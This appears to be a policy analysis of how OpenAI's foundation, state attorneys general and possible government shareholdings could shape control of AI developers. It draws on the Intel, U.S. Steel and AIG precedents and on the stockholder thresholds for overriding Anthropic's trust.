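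Removing Altman may also have become harder. The company's bylaws of October 2025 require two-thirds of its non-employee directors to vote to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so, as it did in 2023. The claim comes second-hand from an expert witness for Musk, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, six of the eight shared directors who are not employees would have to agree. The foundation could avoid this requirement by replacing directors first, but the shared directors would again have to vote against themselves or their colleagues.

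### The first year's record

In its September 2026 assessment, published before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on twenty commitments. It judged that five were met and presumed that another eight were, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated three as "potentially noncompliant" and none as a definite breach. Its ratings for some of the commitments most important to the foundation's control were as follows.

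| Commitment | Rating in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The foundation keeps Class N and its power over directors | Compliant |
| The safety committee can halt releases | Compliant |
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant |
| The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant |
| A majority of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant |
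| The foundation gives notice of major governance changes | Presumed compliant |
| The company publishes an annual report on its mission | To be determined |

The complaint about resources is the most telling because the foundation has the legal means to fix it. The company must provide, free of charge, the people, models and services that the foundation reasonably needs, and the foundation's board settles any disagreement about what those are. However, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff assigned to overseeing the company. The foundation also had no chief executive. It may have had unannounced help, but a committee of part-time directors could hardly follow the work of thousands of employees by itself.

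Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial gives some support to this criticism. Taylor, who chairs the foundation, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. That fairly describes who does the research, but he left out that the agreements also give the foundation the job of checking that work.

The case that the company ignored the mission-only rule is weaker. Not For Private Gain inferred this largely from the Hugging Face attack, which it considered foreseeable, but OpenAI's staff could have misjudged the danger without considering stockholders' money. When California later sued over the attack, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened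 its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His comments defended the company's conduct but did not establish what the foundation knew.

### State officials and a federal stockholder

Elected state officials supervise the foundation, and the president cannot dismiss them. They might be useful allies if the federal government sought too much influence over OpenAI.

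California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is willing to act when the federal government is not. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI development and signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. Bonta nevertheless subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 16 November 2026 he sued the foundation and the company. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

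The lawsuit relies on laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices rather than on charity law, so it does not test whether an attorney general can make the foundation do its job. It does raise doubts about how much California learns as a supervisor. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Under the memorandum, his office was to receive "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

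The attorneys general would be most useful against a federal stockholder if the government openly asked for a change in the rules. If the government wanted to appoint directors, for example, the foundation would have to give notice before giving up its sole right to appoint them, and either state could go to court. A purchase of 5% of the ordinary stock with no special rights would probably not require notice. If a federal official called a foundation director to suggest that a contract depended on a particular decision, the attorneys general might never hear about it.

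Christiano, one of only two foundation directors with no seat on the company's board, is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce. The OpenAI Foundation says that he will recuse himself at the center from model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. This protects the government's work from his loyalty to OpenAI, but the federal government still has influence over him as his employer. He may be hard to intimidate, since he has said publicly that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level, but a successor might be easier to pressure.

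The state officials could also exert political pressure themselves. California has a lot to lose if OpenAI leaves. The first commitment in the state's memorandum is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists this among Bonta's achievements. Venture capital for AI, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An attorney general could go easy on the company to protect that income, or threaten to oppose a transaction to win jobs for the state. Bonta's lawsuit suggests that the income has not stopped him from acting against OpenAI, but his successors may act differently.

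The federal government would find it harder to neutralise supervisors in two states than in one, since officials in both would have to stand aside. But those officials can do so without breaking any promise, by letting the 21 days pass without acting. California's memorandum also ends if both parties consent in writing, so a future attorney general who shared the federal government's aims could release the foundation from it.

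## How a government can hold shares in an AI developer

A government that takes a stake in a company can negotiate its financial rights and its voting rights separately. At Intel, the US government took shares and agreed to vote them with the board on most matters. At U.S. Steel, it received veto rights but no claim on the profits. Senator Sanders has proposed putting half the equity of the leading AI companies into a public fund that would vote its own shares. After the government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG) in 2008, three independent trustees voted its stake of nearly 78%.

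| Form of holding | Example | Who casts the votes | What the government itself can block | Share in the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stake with restricted votes | Intel, about 10% | The Commerce Department, normally as the board recommends | Very little | Yes |
| Golden share | U.S. Steel | Its private owner, apart from one director whom the government appoints | A list of decisions | No |
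| Public fund | Sanders's bill, 50% | A commission of presidential nominees | Whatever half the votes can defeat | Yes |
| Stake voted by trustees | AIG, 77.9% | Three trustees | A sale of the stake | Yes |

For a trustee body, the form of the holding could matter more than its size.

### Intel's promise of votes

The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, using money it had already earmarked for the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), which includes the agreement, $5.7 billion came from an existing grant and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave programme. In return, the Commerce Department was to receive up to 433 million shares.

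Intel (2025) called this "passive ownership", with no seat on the board and no rights to information. The shares do carry votes, but the agreement requires the department to vote for every nominee and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against any that it does not. The department must also be present at shareholder meetings so that its shares count towards a quorum.

A promise like this strengthens whoever is already on the board. If every share votes, opponents of the board need more than half of the total, all of it from the 90.1% that the government does not own, so they must win about 55.5% of the other stockholders' votes. At a company whose trustees choose most of the directors, the same promise would usually put the government's votes behind the trustees' choices.

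The agreement makes exceptions, however, that let the department vote as it likes on anything that would breach the deal or make it materially harder for Intel to meet its obligations. They also cover any vote that seeks to end Intel's relationship with the federal government or would materially damage that relationship. If a government held Anthropic shares on these terms and stockholders proposed that the company refuse military work, the government could vote against the proposal whatever the board advised. If the trustees' directors were the people refusing the work, the government might also argue that a vote about the trustees fell under the exception.

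Congress can loosen the promise further, because the department can amend the agreement without Intel's consent to the extent that a new federal statute requires it. A presidential order would not be enough. Intel warned its investors that enforcing a contract against the government is "inherently uncertain" and that no other agency or branch had promised to support the deal.

Some of the government's influence over Intel doesn't depend on votes. It received five-year warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, the part that makes chips for others, falls below 51%. Intel's directors can still sell the foundry, but the government could then use the warrants and dilute other stockholders' stakes. A government could ask an AI developer for warrants that took effect if the company moved its data centres abroad or gave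 up defence contracts.

The limits on how the US government can transfer its Intel shares would be worth copying. It could not transfer them for a year, and after that it can do so only through broadly syndicated offerings, which spread the shares among many buyers and so prevent it from handing the whole block to one ally or competitor.

A government that holds shares in a company can also do business with it. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of convertible preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. Together with a warrant, the stock could give the department about 15% of the company. The department also guaranteed the company a minimum price for its main product and arranged to buy magnets from a new factory. An MP Materials director who displeased the department would therefore risk losing this commercial support as well as the department's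 votes.

### The U.S. Steel vetoes

The government acquired its golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy the business. Nippon owns all the ordinary stock. The golden share pays the government nothing, but it lets the government appoint one independent director, and the company needs its written consent to:

- reduce the investment that Nippon promised to make;
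- change U.S. Steel's name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
- move its legal home out of the United States;
- transfer production or jobs abroad;
- make a material acquisition of a competing American business;
- close or idle certain American plants, or take certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

While Trump is president, he or someone he designates must give the consent. Afterwards, the Treasury and Commerce departments must give it.

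Several of these vetoes let the government in effect make U.S. Steel carry on with its operations, because the company needs permission to invest less or shut a plant. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to end slab processing at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told its chief executive that Trump would use the golden share.

For an AI developer, that could mean a veto over pausing the training of a model, withdrawing one from the market or cutting spending on data centres. Even if trustees had spent years assembling a cautious board, it could need a president's permission to take these steps. The trustees would keep all their rights to elect directors, but the veto would apply whichever directors they elected.

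A golden share would also be fairly easy to combine with the powers of OpenAI's foundation. OpenAI Group generally needs the foundation's approval to create shares that vote for directors, but a share with only vetoes over business decisions might not need it. The foundation's directors could still block such a share through their influence over the company's board.

### How trustees came to vote the government's shares in AIG

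In September 2008, AIG was close to bankruptcy, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. One condition was that AIG issue preferred stock with 79.9% of the votes. Yale's case study *The Rescue of American International Group Module F* explains that the figure fell to 77.9% in November, after the Treasury bought other AIG stock and obtained a warrant for 2% more. The government wanted to stay below 80% for accounting reasons.

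Officials then had to find someone to hold the stock. According to a 2010 oversight report to the U.S. Congress, neither the Treasury nor the Federal Reserve had the authority to own it. Scott Alvarez, then the Federal Reserve's general counsel, later told interviewers there was "a good argument" that the Fed could have owned the stock, but that it had policy reasons to avoid the question. He also testified that a company's lender and its owner do not always want the same thing. The New York Fed also had supervisory and monetary duties to protect. It therefore created the AIG Credit Facility Trust on 16 January 2009, with three trustees to vote the stock.

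The New York Fed appointed the trustees after consulting the Treasury. *Statement of the Trustees of the AIG Credit Facility Trust* (Considine, Feldberg and Foshee, 2009), their evidence to Congress, describes their backgrounds. Jill Considine had recently spent six years on the New York Fed's board. Chester Feldberg had worked for the New York Fed for 36 years before moving to Barclays. Douglas Foshee ran the energy company El Paso and chaired the board of the Houston branch of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

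The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009) barred anyone who currently worked for the New York Fed, the Treasury or AIG from serving as a trustee, as well as anyone with a material financial interest in the New York Fed "other than a Federal Reserve pension". Each trustee earned $100,000 a year. When Foshee resigned in February 2010, the New York Fed chose his successor too, the fund manager Peter Langerman (New York Fed, *Statement Regarding Appointment of New Trustee to AIG Credit Facility Trust*, 2010).

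### Whose interests the AIG trustees served

The trustees held the stock "for the sole benefit of the Treasury", and any money it earned was to go into the government's general fund. They saw their job as getting the best value for taxpayers. The agreement also recorded the New York Fed's view that two other aims were consistent with this one: helping AIG repay its debts and avoiding disruption to financial markets. Before signing, the trustees pointed out that these aims could conflict, and the government made clear that they were not binding.

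The trustees formally had "absolute discretion and control" over the stock, but the agreement limited this. It required them to vote for four changes to AIG's charter. They could not join the board, or elect anyone who had been an officer, director or senior employee of the New York Fed or Treasury in the previous year. They needed the New York Fed's approval to sell any stock. After consulting the Treasury, the New York Fed could disqualify a trustee whom it reasonably judged untrustworthy or derelict in their duties. The Federal Reserve's governors could end the trust by withdrawing their authorisation for the rescue.

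The stock did not reach the trustees until 4 March 2009, largely because AIG operated in all fifty states and about 140 foreign jurisdictions, each with its own rules on who may control an insurer. A government that bought a large stake in an AI developer with customers around the world might face similar delays.

### What the trustees did with their votes

At AIG's annual meeting in June 2009, the trustees voted on ten of the eleven proposals. Because of a court challenge, they did not vote on the eleventh, which would have authorised enough new common stock for the trust to convert its preferred shares. The agreement had obliged them to support this change, among others.

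They did vote for a reverse split, which turned every 20 common shares into one. This cut the number of shares in issue from about 3 billion to 150 million but left AIG's authorised total at 5 billion. AIG could then issue 4.85 billion more shares, more than enough for the conversion. A holder with 78% of the votes had found another way to the same result, and a controlling stockholder might do the same under any charter that protects trustees by listing the changes stockholders may not make.

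The trustees used their power mainly to replace the board. By the annual meeting of 2010, they had nominated 11 of AIG's 13 directors. After a public outcry over bonuses, they also pressed AIG's chief executive, Edward Liddy, to review the company's pay and asked for progress reports at least quarterly. They did not try to run the business. Considine and colleagues argued that a "shadow board" would drive away the capable directors AIG needed.

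The arrangement ended on 14 January 2011. AIG repaid the New York Fed, and the trustees converted their stock into nearly 563 million common shares and gave them to the Treasury. These shares and its other holdings gave the Treasury direct ownership of 92.1% of AIG. The Treasury sold all its shares by the end of 2012, and those from the trust brought in about $17.6 billion.

The trustees held the votes in AIG for only two years, after which the government held them itself. That did little harm because the government was trying to sell the insurer. A trust holding shares in an AI developer would be of little use if it returned them to the state just as the technology became most powerful.

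### Critics of the AIG trust

At the House hearing in May 2009, some members of Congress questioned whether the trustees were independent of the New York Fed, AIG's lender. The trustees had to send the New York Fed their minutes and regular reports. Its representatives attended nearly every AIG board meeting, while the trustees attended none. It had about 15 officials stationed at AIG full time, and the trustees relied on them for much of their information. The trustees said they were not accountable to the New York Fed and applied their own judgment. They also said a separate staff of analysts would have been an unnecessary cost. They hired their own advisers when they saw a need, but relying on the lender's officials for much of their information still made them likely to see AIG as the lender did.

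Other critics worried instead that the trustees answered to too few people. J.W. Verret, a law professor at George Mason University, thought the agreement gave them too much protection from lawsuits. The Mercatus Center's *Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement* summarises his testimony, which also examined a clause that let trustees pursue business opportunities for their own profit without offering them to AIG or the government. Another commentator noted that little prevented the trustees from electing their friends.

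Two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the government controlled AIG. Starr International, one of AIG's largest stockholders, brought both cases over the government's stake. In 2012 a federal judge in New York dismissed one, finding that the New York Fed did not control AIG, partly because the trustees had discretion over the votes. In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims looked at how the arrangement worked in practice. He pointed to AIG's handpicked chief executive and the hundreds of advisers on its premises, evidence that he said "belies any conclusion that the operations of the trust were independent". He awarded no damages. His ruling has no force as precedent because an appeals court later vacated it, finding that the claims belonged to AIG rather than Starr.

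Wheeler's account of the facts is still more useful for judging the design. The New York Fed's power over AIG came mostly from its loan, and it would have kept that power no matter how carefully the trustees voted. A government could have similar power over an AI developer that depended on one of its contracts.

The AIG case is weak evidence on whether trustees would stand up to a government, because nobody expected AIG's trustees to do so. They told Congress that they, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were "all working toward the same goal". The government was the beneficiary of AIG's trust, whereas Anthropic's trustees have a public purpose that a government might oppose. If an AI developer copied the AIG agreement word for word, its trustees would have to look after the value of the state's shares, which is close to the pressure Anthropic created its trust to resist.

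### OpenAI's offer and Trump's response

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April 2026 that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI* reports, citing CNBC, that Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in 2025, the year Trump signed an order calling for a national sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments.

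In June Trump confirmed the talks and spoke of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner". According to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, the Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had offered 5% of its equity, worth $42.6 billion at its latest valuation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5%. OpenAI would donate the shares, so taxpayers would not have to buy them.

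Altman also proposes that Anthropic, Google and Meta give up similar stakes. None is known to have agreed, and in early July a source said the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake. No final terms for OpenAI's stake have emerged, and Trump later left the question open, saying "I might."

Artvoice reports that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government didn't need a new one for its Intel stake because it could convert grants that Congress had already funded. A donation to a fund that doesn't yet exist is harder, particularly if the fund is meant to pay citizens.

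Nobody has announced who would vote the shares. The answer may depend on a disagreement inside the administration, described in TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants to use AI stock to start "Trump accounts", investment accounts for American children. Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Children can't vote shares, so unless the shares were non-voting, the votes under Bessent's plan would have to go to parents, a fund manager or the Treasury. Under Lutnick's plan, they would go to whoever ran the fund, and a president could well have a say in that.

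The votes attached to a 5% stake would have little direct effect. They could not elect a director at OpenAI, and at Anthropic a 5% stake held entirely as Class A stock would carry roughly 4% of the general vote. They would matter mainly as part of a larger coalition, for example in a vote to override the trustees.

### Sanders's plan for half the equity

The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. Companies that reach that level later would also have to pay. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*, companies that also do other business would have to separate it from their AI operations, so that the public would own half of the AI business.

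Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, which comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

Unlike the other proposals, the bill specifies who would vote the shares. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes a commission of seven members, whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. The commission would use its votes "to block decisions that hurt the American people" and promote policies that help them. Members would have to sell any financial interests in the companies.

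This commission would have more democratic legitimacy than the AIG trustees, since elected politicians would choose its members in public. Its aims would also be much broader. The AIG trustees could ask whether a decision raised the value of the stock, but seven commissioners could disagree for months about what hurts the American people. A president whose party controlled the Senate could probably find seven people who agreed with him on that, so the commission might not be independent of the White House, even though it would be independent of the companies.

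Under the companies' present charters, the fund could own half of Anthropic or OpenAI and still be unable to choose a single director. A federal law could override these arrangements, and Sanders would presumably want it to, since he seeks "a significant seat at the table" for the public. Such a law could accidentally abolish the trustee bodies if Congress didn't make an exception for them.

The fund's voting power might also shrink over time. TAG24 describes OpenAI and Anthropic as loss-making, and a company without profits is unlikely to pay much in dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares, and the votes attached to them, to cover its annual 5% payout. If it sold 5% of its shares each year, a 50% stake would fall to about 30% after ten years.

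The bill must pass Congress, and TAG24 gives it "virtually no chance" of doing so. It matters more as a sign of what a future majority might attempt and of how widely politicians now disagree about the right size for a government stake. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake to 10% of any listed company.

### Gains without votes

Sanders and Trump would both give people who own no stocks a share in an industry that might make their work less valuable. Sanders thinks the public should share in the wealth because companies trained their models on books, journalism and research that millions of people produced. In Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*, he says AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Trump prefers to talk about partnership.

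The US government's stake in Intel shows that such a share can be profitable. The $8.9 billion stake was worth $67 billion by July 2026, according to Artvoice. If the government had given Intel the same money as plain grants, it would have received no stock. But one successful investment doesn't prove that governments choose well, and Intel's stock could have fallen.

Sanders overstates his case when he says that the public could not lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". The public would not have paid for the shares, so it could not lose money spent on them. But people would come to rely on the annual payments, and the companies might pay less tax or invest less after giving up half their equity.

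A fund holding non-voting stock, such as Anthropic's Class N, would receive the same gains per share as any other investor but would have almost no power over the trustees. A charter could therefore satisfy people who mainly want to spread the wealth, and they have no reason to threaten the trustees.

The argument for a public voice requires votes or some other power. Sanders says that billionaires should not make decisions about AI "behind closed doors", and that Americans must be able to slow the technology down. This is a serious argument against both Anthropic's design and OpenAI's, but Congress can already slow AI down by passing a law. Ownership helps most where a law is too blunt, such as a decision about one model that must be made within days. It can also help when Congress can't agree on a law, though Congress may not agree on a fund then either.

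### When the regulator is also an owner

Critics object that a government with shares in a company will go easy on it. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this concern about OpenAI's offer. The government already makes decisions that such a conflict could affect. Artvoice reports that shortly before the offer became public, the government had held up the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and made Anthropic temporarily limit access to its most advanced models. Artvoice interprets the 5% proposal as an attempt to make the government a partner instead of a regulator.

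The strength of the conflict depends on the size of the stake and on who receives the money. If a safety order cut the value of the companies by 10%, a 5% stake in OpenAI would lose about $4 billion, a very small amount for a federal government that spends some $7 trillion a year. Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's annual payment would fall by about $100. Voters would complain to the president about the smaller payments, and most of them would never learn of the accident that the order had prevented.

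Defenders of public stakes can reply that the government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, and few people think that corporation tax makes regulation impossible. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection. But the tax applies to every company at the same rate, so it gives officials no reason to favour one over another, whereas a stake in OpenAI alone would. Altman's idea of equal stakes in several companies would reduce the incentive for favouritism, and Sanders's automatic tax on newcomers would reduce it further. Both would still leave the government with an interest in the profits of the whole industry.

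Another reply is that a public owner should care more about safety than a private one. If an AI system caused a disaster, private stockholders could lose only their investment, while citizens would bear the rest of the damage, so a fund owned by all citizens would have reason to prevent it. This is right in principle, but officials would have to weigh the risk of a disaster against a payment that people expect every year.

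The government could also separate the jobs of owner and regulator, as it tried to at AIG by giving the votes to trustees. This works only if regulators don't benefit from the shares and the people who vote the shares don't take instructions from regulators. At AIG, the same institution lent the money, appointed the trustees and supplied much of what they knew about the company. Sanders's commissioners would owe their jobs to the president, who also appoints the heads of the agencies that oversee AI. Neither arrangement does much to separate the owner from the regulator.

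Intel warned investors that the government's stake, together with its "substantial additional powers" over laws and regulations, might limit the deals Intel could make, partly because other companies might be unwilling to join them. It also warned that foreign governments might apply subsidy rules or other restrictions to it because Washington owned part of the company, which earned 76% of its revenue abroad. An AI developer with a mission to benefit humanity would face the same problem abroad, and its trustees would have to persuade people in other countries that the American government's shares had not changed whom the company served.

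## Who can overrule the trustees, and how a state's votes would count

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can override Anthropic's trustees, so a state's shares could threaten a trustee body even if they never elected a director. The size of the required supermajority determines whether a state could use this override and whether it could stop everyone else from using it.

### The thresholds before Anthropic's listing

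Morley and colleagues described three ways to make a change that would materially alter the trust or its rights. The trustees could agree on it with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also make the change alone, but Anthropic did not say in 2023 how large that supermajority had to be. These rules covered the charter, the main contracts between the trust and the company, and the trust agreement, which governs how the trustees work and choose their successors.

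The figures became public in 2024, when a blogger at AI Lab Watch obtained the charter from the State of Delaware. The resulting post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes a clause that gave stockholders two ways to override the trustees, either of which was enough. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust gained the right to elect its third director.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
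|---|---|---|
| All voting stock counted together | 75% | 85% |
| Three groups counted separately | More than half of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

The clause measures these percentages against all the shares outstanding, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Non-voting preferred stock does not count. The trust's own Class T votes do not count either, so the trustees could not help defeat an override. Accounts published in 2026, before the listing, still put the main threshold at 85%.

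A stockholder who wanted to protect the trustees had to be able to block both ways of overruling them. Holding more than 15% of all the votes would block one. Blocking the other took more than half of the Series A, or more than a quarter of either the founders' stock or the other preferred stock. A government might have bought that much preferred stock from willing investors.

The blogger complained that Anthropic's public reference to "sufficiently large supermajorities" was misleading if it meant this clause. Until November 2025, a bare majority in each of the three groups was enough. The complaint seems fair, although the founders and two sets of investors would all have had to agree.

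### When the directors must agree too

Changing the charter's provisions on Class T, or its rules for amending them, also required the votes of at least 75% of the directors. On the five-member board of the time, that meant four directors, including at least two of the three the trust would elect. On a seven-member board, it would mean six, including at least three of the trust's four. Any two directors could therefore block a change, regardless of how many stockholders supported it.

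This makes the override much weaker than it sounds. It requires the consent of the trustees' directors, though not of the trustees themselves, and the trustees can dismiss a director who seems likely to consent. Delaware's default rules also favour the trustees, because stockholders cannot amend a charter until the board has proposed the amendment.

Another clause seemed to bar Anthropic from weakening the trust's rights at all while Class T stock existed, and to let only the trust decide to convert that stock. Under that reading, the override would have almost no effect. The blogger, who does not claim legal expertise, found this reading hard to believe and suspected a misunderstanding.

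The trust agreement may be easier to change because it is separate from the charter, so the 75% board rule may not protect it. If the stockholder supermajority is enough by itself, as Morley and colleagues imply, stockholders could rewrite the rules on who becomes a trustee without changing the Class T share. For a state, that would be better than abolishing the trust, because the trustees would still elect most of the board and the state would have a say in who they were.

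### Founders and employees together

The listing changed who takes part in an override. All five classes of the listed company's stock are common stock, so an override could no longer go through the preferred stockholders as it had before. According to thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them.

The employees' votes come from Class E. In the prospectus, Anthropic says that this class votes only on "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The three accounts are consistent if the employees would break a tie between founders who want to change the trust and trustees who object.

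If the founders' 50.1% of the general vote and the employees' agreement are enough to overrule the trustees, a government that held every Class A share could neither force an override nor block one. For the founders and employees to be enough, the 75% board rule would also have to be gone or apply only to some changes. Otherwise, they would still need the support of most of the trust's own directors.

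A government could hardly acquire Class E, which goes only to employees. But employees are not neutral judges of the trustees, because many also own ordinary stock, whose price could fall after a decision to hold back a model. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Employees waiting to sell might be unusually impatient with cautious trustees. On the other hand, some may have joined Anthropic because it had a trust, and they would know more than most outside investors about the risks that worried the trustees.

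Managers also decide who belongs to this electorate, because they hire and dismiss employees. A chief executive who wanted to please a government could not use this power to rig a vote quickly, but over several years the staff might come to share management's view.

If the founders left and the charter gave their part in an override to the Class A holders, a state with more than half of Class A would need only the employees' agreement to overrule the trust. If the charter instead required a supermajority of all stockholders, the state's power would depend on the threshold.

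### How much stock a state needs to block an override

If an override needs a fraction q of all the votes, any holder with more than 1 − q can block it. For example, if the threshold is 85%, a holder with more than 15% of the votes can block an override.

A smaller holder that opposes an override also makes it harder to pass. If a state has a fraction s of the votes, an override needs q / (1 − s) of the other stockholders' votes without the state's support, and only (q − s) / (1 − s) with it. The table gives these shares at Anthropic's two earlier thresholds.

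| State's share of all votes | 85% threshold, state opposed | 85% threshold, state in favour | 75% threshold, state opposed | 75% threshold, state in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.5% | 84.2% | 78.9% | 73.7% |
| 10% | 94.4% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 70.6% |
| 20% | Impossible | 81.3% | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| 50% | Impossible | 70% | Impossible | 50% |

A small stake helps a state block an override much more than it helps pass one. At the 85% threshold, if a state with 10% of the votes opposes an override, the support needed among the other voters rises from 85% to 94.4%. If the state votes in favor, the support needed falls only to 83.3%. A state with half the votes can block any override alone but needs 70% of the remaining votes to pass one.

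A high threshold therefore protects trustees from a hostile state, but it also protects trustees whom the state has captured. If a government had steered the trustees' elections for several years and owned 16% of the votes, it could block an attempt to undo this even if every other stockholder voted for it.

Lowering the threshold to 75% would make captured trustees easier to remove, because the government would need more than 25% of the votes to keep them in place. But a government with half the votes could then remove trustees who had resisted it if it won half of the remaining votes. No threshold solves both problems, so the best choice depends on whether the state is more likely to try to remove the trustees or to have captured them already.

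### A state's votes at the listed Anthropic

If every Class A holder votes, a state with 20% of the class casts 9.98% of the general vote while Class F exists, because Class A as a whole has 49.9%. When Class F ends, the same shares will give it 20%.

Suppose the listed company has an override that needs 85% of the general vote. A state would need just over 30% of Class A to block it while Class F exists, and just over 15% afterwards. A government that already had 20% of Class A would therefore gain a veto when Class F ended, without buying another share. Until then, the founders also have a veto, because no one can reach 85% without their 50.1%.

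The government would probably see the change coming, and the 90-day wait before Class F ends would give it time to buy and the trustees time to prepare.

A deadlock among the founders could have the same effect sooner, because Class F votes would then generally split the same way as Class A votes. A state with 20% of Class A would in effect control 20% of the total vote, enough to block an override that needs 85%, while the founders were still there.

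### Non-voting stock

Non-voting stock makes votes cheaper for a state to acquire. About a third of Anthropic's outstanding stock is non-voting Class N, counting the shares held by Amazon, Google and the company's Public Benefit Fund. A state that bought 10% of the company from Class A holders would therefore have about 15% of Class A. At the offering price of $83, this would cost roughly $110 billion. Getting 30% of Class A would cost about $220 billion, and the state's own buying would probably push up the price.

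Few governments could quietly buy a stake that large on the stock market. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in its offering, according to The Tech Portal. A government that bought all of them would have held only about 11% of Class A shares and less than 6% of the general vote.

A state might do better to buy from one large holder, such as Amazon. Amazon's Class N stock would generally convert to Class A on sale, enlarging that class and giving the state about 18% of it. That would carry 9% of the general vote while Class F existed and 18% afterwards, enough to block an 85% override. The stake was worth around $160 billion at the offering price. Holders of more than 0.5% cannot sell for up to 365 days after the listing, so such a deal might have to wait.

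The same conversion would reduce the voting power of a state that already had Class A shares. If Amazon and the other Class N holders sold all their shares to unaffiliated buyers, Class A would grow by about half. A state with 15% of the class would then have 10%.

The gap between ownership and votes would be largest under a plan like Senator Sanders's. If Anthropic issued enough new Class A stock to give a public fund half the company, the fund would have around 60% of Class A, because about a third of the older stock has no vote. The fund would cast about 30% of the general vote while Class F existed and about 60% afterwards.

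### Stockholders who do not vote

In most stockholder votes, when some owners don't vote, everyone else's votes count for more. If only 70% of Class A votes were counted, a state with 20% of the class would cast nearly 12% of the votes in an ordinary resolution, compared with 9.98% at full turnout.

Low turnout makes an override harder to pass if it is measured against all outstanding votes. If an override needed 85% of the general vote at the listed Anthropic, the founders would supply 50.1% and would need the remaining 34.9% from Class A, which is about 70% of the class. If turnout in Class A were lower than that, the override would fail even if everyone who voted supported it. Many small investors never vote, so a state could probably block an override with much less than 30% of Class A.

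If a government that had promised to be a passive owner abstained, its shares would count against every override. With 10% of all the votes, its abstention would mean that an override needed 94.4% of the other stockholders' votes, the same as if it had voted no. To be neutral, it would have to split its votes in the same proportions as everyone else's, as the founders' LLC generally does in a deadlock.

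A promise to vote as the board recommends, like the one the US government made at Intel, would also favor one side, normally the trustees, even if the state had captured them and they had chosen compliant directors.

### Issuing new shares

Issuing new shares can create a blocking stake or dilute an existing one until it can no longer block. Anthropic would have to enlarge Class A by a quarter to give a state 20% of it without taking shares from anyone else, and double it to give the state half. Either issue would dilute every other Class A holder but would not change the founders' 50.1%.

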